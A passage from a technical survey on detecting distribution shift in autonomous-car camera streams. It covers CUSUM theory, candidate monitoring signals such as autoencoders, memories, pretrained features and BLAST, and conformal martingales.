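Maximum likelihood gives the same formula. $W_n$ is the evidence from frame $k$ to frame $n$, maximized over all possible starting frames $k$. CUSUM therefore compares the hypothesis that the distribution changed at the most plausible moment with the hypothesis that it has not changed.

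### Why the run length is at least $e^b$

The proof uses a close relative of CUSUM, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic. CUSUM takes the largest of the likelihood ratios for the possible starting frames, and Shiryaev–Roberts adds them all up:

$$R_n = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\ \prod_{i=k}^{n}\frac{g(X_i)}{f(X_i)} = (1+R_{n-1})\,\frac{g(X_n)}{f(X_n)}, \qquad R_0 = 0.$$

If nothing has changed, the average of $g(X_n)/f(X_n)$ is $\int f(x)\,\frac{g(x)}{f(x)}\,dx = \int g(x)\,dx = 1$. On average, $R_n$ then rises by exactly one per frame, so its expected value at a false alarm equals the expected number of frames before that alarm. (This step relies on the optional stopping theorem.) A sum of positive terms is at least as large as its largest term, so when CUSUM reaches $b$, $R_n$ is at least $e^b$. Therefore

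$$\mathrm{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau] = \mathbb{E}_\infty[R_\tau] \ge e^b.$$

Saha and Ramdas also show that for detectors in this family, including CUSUM, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ frames is at most $m/e^b$. The risk of a false alarm therefore can't be concentrated in the early frames, as it was in the silly example. If $e^b$ equals the number of frames in ten hours, the chance of a false alarm in the first hour is at most 10%, close to the 9.5% from the exponential approximation.

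### Why the delay is about $b/D$

After the change, $W_n$ climbs by $D(g\|f)$ per frame on average, so it takes about $b/D(g\|f)$ frames to reach $b$. This estimate can be made more precise with Wald's identity, by which the expected value of a sum of independent steps at a stopping time is the average step multiplied by the expected number of steps. The sum usually ends slightly above $b$, and this overshoot adds a little to the delay.

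CUSUM's expected detection delay is longest when the frames before the change leave $W$ at zero, since a few odd frames beforehand would raise $W$ and shorten the delay. Lorden's and Pollak's criteria therefore have the same value for CUSUM, and researchers can measure it by simulating a change at the first frame.

### In what sense CUSUM is optimal

No rule with the same average run length as CUSUM has a shorter worst-case delay under Lorden's criterion. Lorden proved this in the limit of rare false alarms, and Moustakides later proved it without that restriction. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, every rule with a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$ has a delay of at least about $|\log\alpha|/D(g\|f)$, and CUSUM with $b=|\log\alpha|$ achieves this bound under both Lorden's and Pollak's criteria.

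Other rules are optimal under other criteria. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) considers a change that comes long after many false alarms, with the detector restarting after each one. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is exactly optimal in this setting, which may describe a car's working life better than Lorden's worst case does. Among rules with the same false-alarm rate, a threshold on single observations, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, has the highest chance of raising the alarm at the frame where the change occurs.

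All these results assume that frames are independent and that $f$ and $g$ are known. Neither assumption holds for a camera stream. The section "Correlated frames and short windows" deals with dependence. An unknown $g$ is easier to handle than dependence. The ideal case still shows how much there is to gain.

### One false alarm in ten hours

Suppose that normal scores are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that a change raises the mean by $\mu$ standard deviations. Then

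$$\ell(x) = \mu x - \frac{\mu^2}{2}, \qquad D(g\|f) = \frac{\mu^2}{2}.$$

Setting $b = \log 720{,}000 \approx 13.49$ is enough for an average run length of 720,000 frames. A single-frame detector with the same false-alarm rate needs a threshold of about 4.69 standard deviations. The table compares the average number of frames each detector takes to detect the change, using $b/D$ for CUSUM.

| Shift in the mean | CUSUM | Single-frame threshold |
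|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 108 frames (5.4 s) | about 72,000 frames (1 hour) |
| 1 | 27 frames (1.35 s) | about 8,900 frames (over 7 minutes) |
| 2 | 7 frames (0.35 s) | 280 frames (14 s) |
| 3 | 3 frames (0.15 s) | 22 frames (1.1 s) |
| 6 | about 1 frame | about 1 frame |

After a shift of one standard deviation, a typical score is 1, which would not be unusual before the change either. The single-frame detector raises an alarm only when a score is at least 3.69 standard deviations above the new mean, which happens about once in 8,900 frames. CUSUM also uses the scores in between. The average of 27 normal scores has a standard deviation of only 0.19, so an average of 1 is more than five standard deviations from normal. The simple rule from the previous section, which raises the alarm after three frames in a row above the 1% threshold, would take about 1,400 frames, or 70 seconds.

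CUSUM's advantage from accumulating evidence across frames disappears for a shift of six standard deviations, because the first frame after the change already exceeds the threshold of 4.69 nine times in ten.

The average delay is 27 frames, with a standard deviation of about ten frames, so roughly one change in ten would take more than two seconds to detect. The bound $e^b$ on the average run length is conservative. A standard approximation that allows for overshoot of the threshold gives an average run length of about 4.6 million frames, or 64 hours. Lowering $b$ to about 11.6 would bring it back to ten hours and cut the average delay to about 24 frames.

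Each tenfold increase in the average run length between false alarms adds only $\log 10/D$ frames to CUSUM's delay. For a shift of one standard deviation, that is 4.6 frames, or less than a quarter of a second. For the same shift, raising the average run length from ten hours to a hundred increases the single-frame threshold's delay from over 7 minutes to about 48 minutes. "What detection delay costs on the road" explains how to choose the threshold.

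The stricter limit, on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, lengthens the detection delay. With the weights that Saha and Ramdas suggest and a limit of 1%, a rough calculation gives a delay of 48 frames, compared with 27, for a one-standard-deviation shift that occurs ten hours into a drive. An extra second of delay seems a lot to accept for a guarantee that covers drives of unlimited length.

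### When $g$ is unknown

Without a sample from $g$, the simplest approach is to choose the smallest shift worth detecting and run CUSUM as if it were the true shift. The bound on false alarms still holds, because its proof depends only on $f$ and on the density used in the formula. If the true shift is different, the only drawback is a longer detection delay than CUSUM would have with $g$ itself.

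Wald's identity gives the average delay when the real shift $\theta$ differs from the shift $\mu$ assumed in the design. The average step is then $\mu(\theta-\mu/2)$ instead of $\mu^2/2$. If $\theta$ is less than half of $\mu$, the average step is negative even after the change, and $W$ reaches the threshold only through random fluctuations. The table gives the average delay in frames for $b=13.49$, using a random-walk approximation where the average step is zero or negative.

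| Real shift | Design assumes 0.5 | Design assumes 1 | Design assumes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 108 | 215 | 41,000 |
| 1 | 36 | 27 | 560 |
| 2 | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Assuming too small a shift delays detection by a few frames, but assuming too large a shift can delay it by half an hour, because the detector then ignores modest scores much as a single-frame threshold does. A low estimate is therefore safer when the size of the shift is uncertain. Veeravalli and Banerjee describe a more formal version of this approach, in which the designer specifies a set of possible distributions and runs CUSUM against the least favourable one, meaning the hardest to detect.

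The generalised likelihood ratio method estimates the shift from the stream instead. At each frame, it finds both the starting frame and the shift that best explain the recent scores:

$$G_n = \max_{1\le k\le n}\ \sup_{\theta}\ \sum_{i=k}^{n}\log\frac{g_\theta(X_i)}{f(X_i)}.$$

In the limit of rare false alarms, the detector's delay matches that of a CUSUM designed for the real shift, whatever that shift is. However, it has no simple update in general, so it has to keep all past scores and search them again at every frame. In practice it searches only a recent window, which has to be long enough to detect the weakest change of interest. For a shift of half a standard deviation, the window needs to be well over 108 frames.

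Mixtures replace the search over shifts with a weighted average of the likelihood ratios. They have the same limiting delay as the generalised likelihood ratio, but their bound on false alarms holds exactly, while the bound for the generalised likelihood ratio holds only approximately. A similar scheme that takes very little compute is to run three CUSUMs side by side, for shifts of 0.5, 1 and 3, and raise each threshold by $\log 3$, or about 1.1. The average run length is still at least 720,000 frames, and the delays become about 117, 29 and 3 frames, almost as short as if the engineers had guessed the shift correctly each time. An unknown shift size therefore adds very little delay, provided the design allows for it. An unknown direction also adds little, since a second CUSUM can detect falling scores.

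### When $f$ is wrong

Errors in $f$ are more serious, because they affect false alarms. The CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation has a real average run length of about 64 hours. If the mean of normal scores on the road is 0.2 instead of 0, perhaps because the calibration images came from a slightly cleaner lens, the average run length falls to about half an hour. With the single-frame threshold, it would fall only from ten hours to about four. The difference arises because CUSUM is sensitive to small lasting shifts, and it can't distinguish an error in $f$ from such a shift.

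Saha and Ramdas avoid specifying $f$. Their detector raises an alarm only when no single distribution in a broad class fits the whole stream. This protects against a poor estimate of $f$, but the detector needs enough normal frames before the change. Like the detectors that compare frames with the recent past, it will probably raise no alarm if a drive begins in heavy rain that never lets up, so a monitor for a learned component still needs a good estimate of $f$. The distribution-free methods in "Conformal p-values and martingales" estimate $f$ from the calibration set without assuming a bell curve.

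### Rain that builds up slowly

When rain builds up slowly, no single density $g$ describes all the frames from $\gamma$ onward. Some versions of CUSUM allow for this. Xie and colleagues describe methods for changes that pass through several phases before settling, and these work without knowledge of how long each phase lasts. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) proposes a CUSUM for signals that keep growing, in which the post-change density depends on the time since the change began. Each possible starting frame then needs its own running total, and the designer has to specify how the signal grows. For rain, this would mean guessing how quickly a shower develops.

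Ordinary CUSUM will still detect a gradual change, but the delay depends on the frame from which it is counted. Suppose the mean score begins to rise by 0.02 standard deviations per frame, and the detector is the CUSUM for a shift of one. The average step is negative for the first 25 frames. Then $W$ begins to climb at an increasing rate, and the alarm comes roughly 58 frames after the rise began. The delay is therefore roughly 58 frames if counted from the start of the rise, but about 33 if counted from the point where the average step stops being negative.

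- Measured from the moment the rain began to strengthen, it is 2.9 seconds.
- Measured from the moment the mean had risen by one standard deviation, it is 0.4 seconds.
- If the learned component copes until the mean has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, the alarm comes 0.85 seconds early.

Under the last of these conventions, the alarm comes before $\gamma$, so the most useful alarm a driver could get would count as false. The scores can't be used to choose between the conventions, since all three describe the same drive and alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos's delays, for example, would be longer if they had measured them from when the rain began to strengthen.

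The delay also depends on how fast the change happens. If the mean score rises ten times more slowly, the alarm comes about 16 seconds after the onset. The detector is much worse when measured by delay, but it warns the car in lighter rain, when the mean has risen by only about 0.6 standard deviations, compared with nearly 1.2 in the faster shower.

Published delays are therefore comparable only if they start from the same event and share the same kind of onset and the same false-alarm rate. A delay means very little without an average run length, because lowering the threshold makes any detector faster. For gradual changes, it would help if researchers also reported how heavy the rain was when the alarm came. That number does not depend on the moment from which the delay is measured, and engineers can compare it directly with the amount of rain the learned component can tolerate.

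## From images to a signal that can be monitored

CUSUM needs one number from each frame, the log-likelihood ratio $\log g(X_n)/f(X_n)$. Engineers can estimate $f$ from calibration scores when $X_n$ is an out-of-distribution score, but they generally can't estimate it when $X_n$ is the image itself. Detectors for cars therefore reduce each frame to a number or short vector, called the monitored signal. The choice of signal determines which changes the detector can find.

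### Why raw pixels are out of reach

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Even the simplest density for that many numbers, a multivariate bell curve, needs a covariance for every pair, or about 11 billion in all. Cai and Koutsoukos had 8,160 training images, too few for the estimated covariance matrix to have the inverse that the density formula requires. Neural networks can fit other densities, but there is usually no sample from which to fit $g$.

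High dimension also slows detection. Suppose each of $D$ pixel values has independent noise with standard deviation 1, and the change moves the mean image by a distance $\delta$ in an unknown direction. An obvious statistic is $n$ times the squared distance between the average of the last $n$ frames and the normal mean image. Without a change, it averages $D$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2D}$. The change adds $n\delta^2$, which has to be several times $\sqrt{2D}$ to stand out, so the number of frames needed grows in proportion to $\sqrt{D}$. *InDiD* (Romanenkova, Stepikin and colleagues, 2022) cites a delay of this order and calls it prohibitive for many real problems. Going from 150,528 values to 100 would reduce the number of frames needed by a factor of about 39, provided the 100 values keep all of the change.

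### What the reduction gives up

Song shows why that proviso is serious. Let $R(x)$ be the signal computed from image $x$. He proves that if $R(X)$ has the same distribution before and after the change, no test that uses only the signal is more likely to detect the change than to raise a false alarm, whatever its threshold or window. He calls this representation blindness. It holds because independent frames give independent signal values, so if the distribution of these values never changes, the detector receives the same kind of data as on an uneventful drive.

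For example, suppose the signal is the average brightness of the frame. When a car built for US roads arrives in the UK, the effect is roughly to flip every frame left to right. A flip leaves the average brightness unchanged, so a CUSUM on brightness could not detect it, and any alarm it raised would be false.

Most signals lose part of a change rather than all of it. Computing a signal can never increase the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

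$$D(g_R\|f_R) \le D(g\|f),$$

where $f_R$ and $g_R$ are the distributions of the signal before and after the change. Since CUSUM's delay is about $b/D$, a signal that keeps a tenth of the divergence takes ten times as long to reveal the change. This comparison assumes that the engineers know both distributions. When they don't know $g$, a short signal can still beat the pixels, because the detector has far fewer directions to search.

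Song's result covers networks trained before the drive, since their weights no longer change. It also assumes independent frames. A change may alter only how successive frames relate to each other, as when a camera freezes. The section "Correlated frames and short windows" covers signals for that case.

It helps if the signal is insensitive to some changes in the images. A signal that stayed the same when the car entered a tunnel would prevent many useless alarms. Ideally, the signal would respond only to changes that harm the learned component, which is the argument for monitoring prediction errors instead (see "Whether a detected change harms the driving system").

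### Reconstruction error

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image $x$ into a bell-curve distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over a short code $z$, and the decoder turns a code drawn from that distribution back into an image $\hat{x}$. Engineers train both networks on normal images alone, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\, D\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big).$$

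The first term penalises poor reconstructions. The second keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, and variants called β-VAEs give this term more weight. The monitored signal is the reconstruction error $s(x)=\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, which should be small for familiar images and large for unfamiliar ones. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) used this error in one of their two kinds of detector.

Reconstruction error adds up over the whole image, so small objects barely affect it. A pedestrian who occupies 10 × 20 pixels takes up 0.4% of a 224 × 224 image. If the error per pixel is ten times higher there than in the rest of the image, the total error rises by less than 4%, which ordinary variation between scenes could easily hide.

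An unfamiliar image can also be easy to reproduce. Fog, for example, removes edges and fine texture, which are hard to reproduce, so it may raise the error less than its effect on the learned component would suggest.

### Distance to the centre of a sphere

The other score that Cai and Koutsoukos used comes from deep support vector data description (SVDD). It needs only an encoder $\phi$, which maps each image to a short vector. The engineers fix a centre $c$, typically the average output of the network before this training starts, and then train the weights $W$ to pull all the normal images towards it:

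$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\phi(x_i;W)-c\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2, \qquad s(x)=\|\phi(x;W)-c\|^2.$$

The second term of the objective discourages large weights. The trained network maps normal images to points inside a small sphere around $c$, and the signal is the squared distance between an image's point and $c$. This signal takes less computation than a reconstruction because it needs no decoder.

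The network can minimise this objective perfectly by mapping every possible image to $c$. The score is then always zero, so the detector cannot distinguish unusual images from normal ones. Designers usually prevent this by leaving out the constant terms in the network's layers and choosing a centre other than zero.

Milder versions of the problem remain. Training rewards the encoder for discarding whatever varies among normal images, and it may also discard features that would have revealed a change. The distance also ignores direction, so images can move to a different part of the sphere without changing the signal. If a change moves them closer to the centre, the score falls, and a detector that flags only high scores will miss the change.

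### Distance to stored images

Yang, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees*, do without a trained network. They store a selection of training images, called memories, and the signal is the distance from the new frame to the nearest one:

$$s(x)=\min_{j}\ d(x,m_j).$$

The distance is based on structural similarity (SSIM), a measure designed to match human judgements of how alike two images look. Within a small patch of the two images, with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$, variances $\sigma_1^2,\sigma_2^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, it is

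$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_1\mu_2+c_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+c_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_{12}+c_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+c_2},$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that keep the fractions stable. The first fraction compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The method combines the values over all patches.

To choose the memories, the algorithm picks a training image at random, sets aside every image within a chosen distance of it, and repeats this with the remaining images. It then tries random swaps and keeps those that bring the training images closer to their nearest memory. In one experiment, the algorithm reduced about 2,000 images to 141 memories in about ten minutes, while training a VAE on the same data took about three hours.

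An earlier version, from *Interpretable Detection of Distribution Shifts in Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2022), came closer to estimating $f$ itself. It placed a small bump of probability around each memory and added up the bumps near the new frame. Each bump drops to exactly zero beyond a fixed distance, so every frame farther than that from all the memories gets a density of zero. A slightly unusual frame and a completely black one can therefore get the same density, whereas the 2024 score gives them different values.

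The 2024 comparison used simulated drives like those described at the start, in which a car brakes for an obstacle. It tested the memories against Cai and Koutsoukos's VAE detector and a β-VAE detector that scores an image by how far its code distribution is from a standard normal distribution. The table gives each detector's average delay in frames.

| Change | Drives | Memories | VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
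| Heavy rain | 74 | 0.0 | 0.0 | missed all |
| Nightfall | 27 | 0.0 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| Fog | 27 | 0.07 | 6.41 | missed all |
| Snow | 27 | 6.0 | 1.29 | missed all |
| Bicycle instead of a car ahead | 27 | 0.0 | 0.85 | missed all |

The β-VAE failed in two ways. Its AUROC on fog was 0.29, so foggy images mostly received lower anomaly scores than clear ones, perhaps because they contain less detail to encode. A second CUSUM for falling scores might have detected them. Its AUROC on snow was 0.99, but the threshold set on validation data was too high to detect any of the snowy drives.

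The zero delays for rain need some caution because the delay was measured only from when the rain setting passed 20. The training images had settings of up to 10, so a detector could start reacting well before then. The false-alarm results come from 26 normal drives, in which the memories gave no false alarms and the VAE gave two. If these drives were as long as the training drives, they total about two and a half minutes.

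The memory detector took about 19 ms per frame, well within the 50 ms between frames. The VAE took 56 ms and the β-VAE 107 ms. The nearest memory also helps explain an alarm, because the monitor can highlight the pixels where that memory differs from the new frame. In these tests, the highlighted areas included the cyclist and, in the attack described earlier, the lines painted on the road.

Simulated drives suit this method because the same kind of road appears repeatedly. SSIM compares patches at the same position in both images, so a familiar street seen from a slightly different angle can be far from every memory. A car in a real city would probably need many more memories, or a distance threshold so loose that small hazards would fall within it.

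### Features from a large pretrained network

All the signals so far learn what is normal from a few thousand images of one road environment. More recent work often uses the features of a foundation model, as in Keser and colleagues' benchmark. If $\phi(x)$ is the network's feature vector, a simple signal is

$$s(x)=(\phi(x)-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x)-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the features of the normal training images. This is the bell-curve model that failed for raw pixels. With 768 features it has about 295,000 covariances instead of 11 billion, and 8,160 images are enough to estimate an invertible matrix. The network itself needs no further training.

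The blind spots depend on how the network was trained. DINO, for example, learns by giving matching features to differently cropped, recoloured and blurred copies of the same photograph. This helps it recognise objects under varied conditions, but also teaches it to ignore some effects of a failing camera. The large differences between networks in the benchmark suggest that engineers need to test a pretrained network on the changes they care about before relying on it.

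### Tracked objects instead of pixels

A monitor can also take its signal from a later stage of the driving system. *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) monitors the list of road users that the car is tracking. The list represents each road user as a short time series of position, speed and orientation.

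JEPA stands for joint embedding predictive architecture. During training, the method hides four time steps of an object's track. One encoder processes the incomplete track, and a second processes the complete track. A small predictor uses the first encoder's output to estimate the second encoder's embeddings (short vectors) for the hidden steps. The second encoder's weights are a slowly moving average of the first's, which helps prevent both encoders from producing the same constant output for every track. The method needs no labelled anomalies. For monitoring, it keeps the largest value of each of the 32 embedding dimensions over the track and passes the result to a standard outlier detector.

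The experiment used nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 real traffic scenes of 20 seconds each, recorded twice a second. Since nuScenes has no labelled anomalies of this kind, Fertig and colleagues made their own by adding about 5 m/s to an object's speed at a single time step. The outlier detectors' best AUROC was 0.877 on the embeddings, compared with 0.698 on the original tracks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of normal objects, the monitor with the highest AUROC detected 23.4% of the altered ones.

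That is a clear improvement, but this kind of error is easy to detect. The experiment changed an object's speed but not its positions, so the speed no longer matched the distance the object had moved. Checking speed against position directly might catch most of these cases, but the experiment doesn't include such a check. The false-alarm rate of 1% of the objects in nuScenes, or roughly 40 an hour, is also high for a driver. It may be acceptable for engineers, who Fertig and colleagues intend to analyze the flagged objects later.

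The object list has a more basic limitation as a monitor for the camera. If rain hides a pedestrian completely, no track exists, and the monitor has nothing to score. The tracker in this experiment used only LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, so a dirty camera lens would not have affected the signal. However, once the driving system has extracted the objects, computing the signal takes only 13.7 million arithmetic operations per object.

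### Training a network to detect changes

None of these training procedures accounts for detection delay. InDiD (Instant Disorder Detection), which Romanenkova and colleagues proposed in 2022, trains a network directly to detect changes quickly. It requires example sequences with labelled change points.

At each frame $t$, the network uses the frames so far to produce a probability $p_t$ of raising the alarm. If the change occurs at frame $\theta$ and there was no earlier alarm, the expected delay is

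$$\sum_{t=\theta}^{\infty}(t-\theta)\,p_t\prod_{k=\theta}^{t-1}(1-p_k).$$

The product is the probability that the alarm has not yet gone off. With $p_t=0.1$ at every frame after the change, the expected delay is nine frames, and with $p_t=0.5$ it is one frame. Ordinary alarm rules switch from "no alarm" to "alarm" at a threshold, which provides no useful gradient for training. This sum varies smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient-based training can reduce it in small steps.

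Since a computer can't add up infinitely many terms, InDiD stops at a frame $h$ and counts any later alarm as if it came at frame $h+1$. This gives a lower bound on the expected delay. A similar expression approximates the time to a false alarm before the change, and the network minimises

$$L=L_{\text{delay}}-c\,L_{\text{false alarm}}.$$

The constant $c$ sets how much extra delay to accept in exchange for a later false alarm. It doesn't guarantee a particular average run length, so engineers still have to calibrate the output.

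For the video experiments, Romanenkova and colleagues used clips from UCF-Crime, a collection of surveillance footage, and labelled the frames at which explosions and road accidents begin. They passed the clips through X3D, a pretrained video network with fixed weights, so the new loss trained only the layers after it. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed changes and false alarms into one number between 0 and 1. An alarm before the change counts as false.

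| Method | Explosions | Road accidents |
|---|---|---|
| InDiD | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Same network, trained to classify each frame as before or after the change | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| TSCP, which compares embeddings of adjacent windows | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| KL-CPD, which compares windows with a learned kernel | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The second row is the fairest comparison, because only the training loss differs. InDiD's advantage depends on the data. On artificial sequences in which one handwritten digit morphs into another, InDiD cut the average delay from 3.4 frames to 2.2 but also lowered the F1 score from 0.99 to 0.90. On simple synthetic signals, conventional methods did as well as InDiD.

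An F1 of 0.53 is also far below what a car needs. The explosion test set had 315 clips, of which only about 15 contained an explosion. A detector that caught 12 of them and raised 18 false alarms would score 0.53. Each clip lasts 16 frames, or about half a second, so this detector would raise a false alarm roughly every nine seconds. The clips are also too short for measuring an average run length of ten hours, or even of a minute.

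The need for labels is a bigger obstacle. Engineers could generate labelled rain, fog and blur in a simulator, but a network trained on these images may respond weakly to other changes, and unforeseen changes matter most in a safety monitor. Labelled training may therefore work best for known hazards, alongside a signal from a model trained only on normal images.

### BLAST: a likelihood on pixels for a fixed camera

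Under stronger assumptions, a likelihood on raw pixels becomes possible after all. Zheng and Mak (2025), in *BLAST*, assume that between change points every frame shows the same underlying image $M$ plus independent noise:

$$X_t = M + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

When a change occurs, a new underlying image replaces $M$. BLAST (Bayesian onLine Structure-Aware change deTection) also assumes that all such images come from one prior distribution, which it learns from reference images. The prior is a Gaussian Markov random field, a bell-curve model in which each pixel depends directly only on nearby pixels. A few small filters describe these dependencies, so the model doesn't have to store a covariance for every pair of pixels. Because the filters capture typical edges and textures, the prior describes what a new scene might look like, and BLAST can use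 it in place of the unknown $g$.

BLAST then tracks the run length $r_t$, the number of frames since the last change. After each new frame, it updates the probability of every possible run length:

$$P(r_t,X_{1:t})=\sum_{r_{t-1}}P(X_t\mid r_t,X_{1:t-1})\,P(r_t\mid r_{t-1})\,P(r_{t-1},X_{1:t-1}).$$

At each frame, the run length either grows by one or returns to zero. If it grows, the new frame should resemble the earlier frames in the run. If it returns to zero, the frame only needs to be plausible under the prior. In the experiments, the prior probability of a change was 1 in 20 at each frame. As with Shiryaev's rule, the output is a probability.

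Zheng and Mak tested BLAST on 35 images of a two-lane street from a fixed camera, each reduced to 50 × 40 pixels. A car enters the scene at frame 16. They compared BLAST with three other methods:

- Hotelling's $T^2$ measures how far the recent average lies from the normal mean, scaled by the normal covariance. Applied to the 15 main directions of variation in the images and accumulated in a CUSUM-like sum, it rose only gradually after the car appeared.
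- Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of images within two blocks of time with the similarity between the blocks. It was also slow to respond.
- MONAD (Multi-Objective Neural Anomaly Detector) uses one neural network to predict the next frame and another to detect objects, then accumulates the evidence. Its statistic had already risen considerably before the car arrived, so it risked a false alarm.

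BLAST's most probable run length grew steadily until the car entered, then dropped to near zero and stayed there. With a prior that ignored image structure, the run length fluctuated. Including image structure in the prior seems to help, but the evidence is one sequence of 35 images, and the comparison doesn't give detection delays at a common false-alarm rate. In separate simulations with 25 × 25 images, MMD quickly detected a change in brightness but had difficulty detecting changes in edges or texture, so its slow detection in the street sequence depends partly on the type of change.

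The model's main assumption, a fixed image $M$, fails on a moving car because every frame shows a different view. In the street test, the picture kept changing while a car crossed the scene, and the run length stayed near zero. That was correct for a fixed camera, but the picture from a moving car changes constantly, so BLAST would probably report a new change at almost every frame.

The other methods would also have problems. Hotelling's $T^2$ can miss a real change because the mean image of a whole drive is a grey blur with a very large variance around it. MMD would find a difference between two blocks of frames whenever the car turned a corner. MONAD would have to predict the car's own motion as well as that of everything else. BLAST has the further problem that its computation per frame grows with the square of the number of pixels, so a one-megapixel image would take 250,000 times as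 much computation as the street images.

A fixed-image model may still be useful in a car. Dirt, cracks and faulty pixels stay in the same place in the image while the scenery moves. Averaging several hundred frames would blur the scenery but leave these defects visible, and the monitor could compare the average with one from a clean camera. This would be slow, but dirt often builds up gradually, which leaves more time to detect it than a sudden downpour does.

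### Choosing a signal

The computing costs in the table come from different hardware and different tasks, so they give only a rough idea.

| Signal or method | Labelled changes needed? | Computing cost | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE reconstruction error | No | 56 ms per frame in the rain test | Small objects; unfamiliar images that are easy to copy |
| Deep SVDD distance | No | One pass through an encoder | Changes in features the encoder discards; moves around or towards the centre |
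| Distance to memories | No | 19 ms per frame in the rain test; grows with the number of memories | Small objects; subtle changes if the distance threshold is loose |
| Pretrained features | No | High: 16 to 27 full-resolution frames a second for Grounding DINO | Effects that the network learned to ignore, possibly including blur |
| JEPA embeddings of tracked objects | No | 13.7 million operations per object, plus the tracker | Objects the tracker never finds; image changes that leave the tracks intact |
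| InDiD | Yes | Small network on top of a video network | Kinds of change absent from the labelled examples |
| BLAST | No | Grows with the square of the number of pixels | Real changes on a moving car, hidden among constant alarms |

Because the blind spots differ, a car can benefit from monitoring two signals at once. Engineers can control the extra false alarms by raising both thresholds by $\log 2$, much as they would raise the thresholds for several CUSUMs on one signal. For a shift of one standard deviation, the higher thresholds add only 1.4 frames to the delay. Song describes the equivalent correction for offline searches and notes that it is stricter than necessary when the signals are correlated, as two scores from the same camera usually are.

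Each CUSUM still needs a good estimate of its own $f$. Reconstruction errors and distances rarely follow a bell curve. Their upper tails, where false alarms arise, are the hardest part to estimate. Many detectors therefore convert the scores into ranks against a calibration set, as "Conformal p-values and martingales" explains.

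## Conformal p-values and martingales

Conformal methods replace each frame's score with its rank among the scores of normal images. A normal frame's rank has a known distribution however the scores are distributed, so engineers don't have to estimate $f$. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues showed in 2003 how to turn a stream of such ranks into a running measure of evidence, and Cai and Koutsoukos adapted the idea to driving in 2020.

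### From a score to a p-value

The method starts from a nonconformity score, which is any score that is high for unusual frames, such as the reconstruction errors and distances in the previous section. Engineers also need a calibration set of $m$ normal images that were not used in training. A network usually reproduces its training images better than new ones, so new normal frames would look unusual if engineers ranked them against the training images.

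Engineers compute the calibration scores $a_1,\dots,a_m$ once, before the drive. During the drive, a frame with score $s_n$ gets the conformal p-value

$$p_n=\frac{1+\#\{i: a_i\ge s_n\}}{m+1}.$$

A new frame's conformal p-value is the share of scores at least as high as its own, counting the new frame itself. If 20 of 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as the frame, its p-value is 21/2,041, or about 0.01.

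The formula relies on exchangeability, the assumption that reordering the observations does not change their joint distribution. If the new score is exchangeable with the calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking, so the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or less is at most 1%. Exchangeability is slightly weaker than independence. For example, shuffled photographs from one randomly chosen day are exchangeable but not independent, because they share that day's weather.

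Cai and Koutsoukos leave out both ones in the formula, so their p-values can be exactly zero, which causes trouble in the next step.

### Betting on small p-values

Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and, before each frame, bets all of it that the next p-value will be small. A standard bet multiplies the money by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. The bet is fair if p-values are uniform between 0 and 1, because the average multiplier is then

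$$\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp = 1.$$

After $n$ frames the gambler has

$$M_n^{\varepsilon}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon p_i^{\varepsilon-1}.$$

This product is the power martingale, a type of test martingale, meaning a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and has no tendency to grow unless the distribution changes. With $\varepsilon=0.5$, each p-value multiplies the evidence by $0.5/\sqrt{p}$. A p-value of 1 halves it, 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so three consecutive frames with p-values of 0.01 raise it from 1 to 125.

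Ville's inequality limits how often this happens by chance. If nothing has changed, then for any $C>1$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(M_n \ge C \text{ for some } n\big)\le \frac{1}{C}.$$

Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the money reaches $C$. No stopping rule can turn a fair game into a profitable one, so the expected final amount is at most 1. The gambler finishes with at least $C$ if the money ever reaches that level, so the probability of reaching it is at most $1/C$. If the alarm threshold is 100, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the drive.

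A p-value of zero breaks this guarantee because its multiplier is infinite. Under Cai and Koutsoukos's formula, about 35 normal frames an hour get a p-value of zero, and each would trigger the alarm. With the two ones restored, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2,041. Its multiplier is about 23, so no single frame can raise the evidence from 1 to 100.

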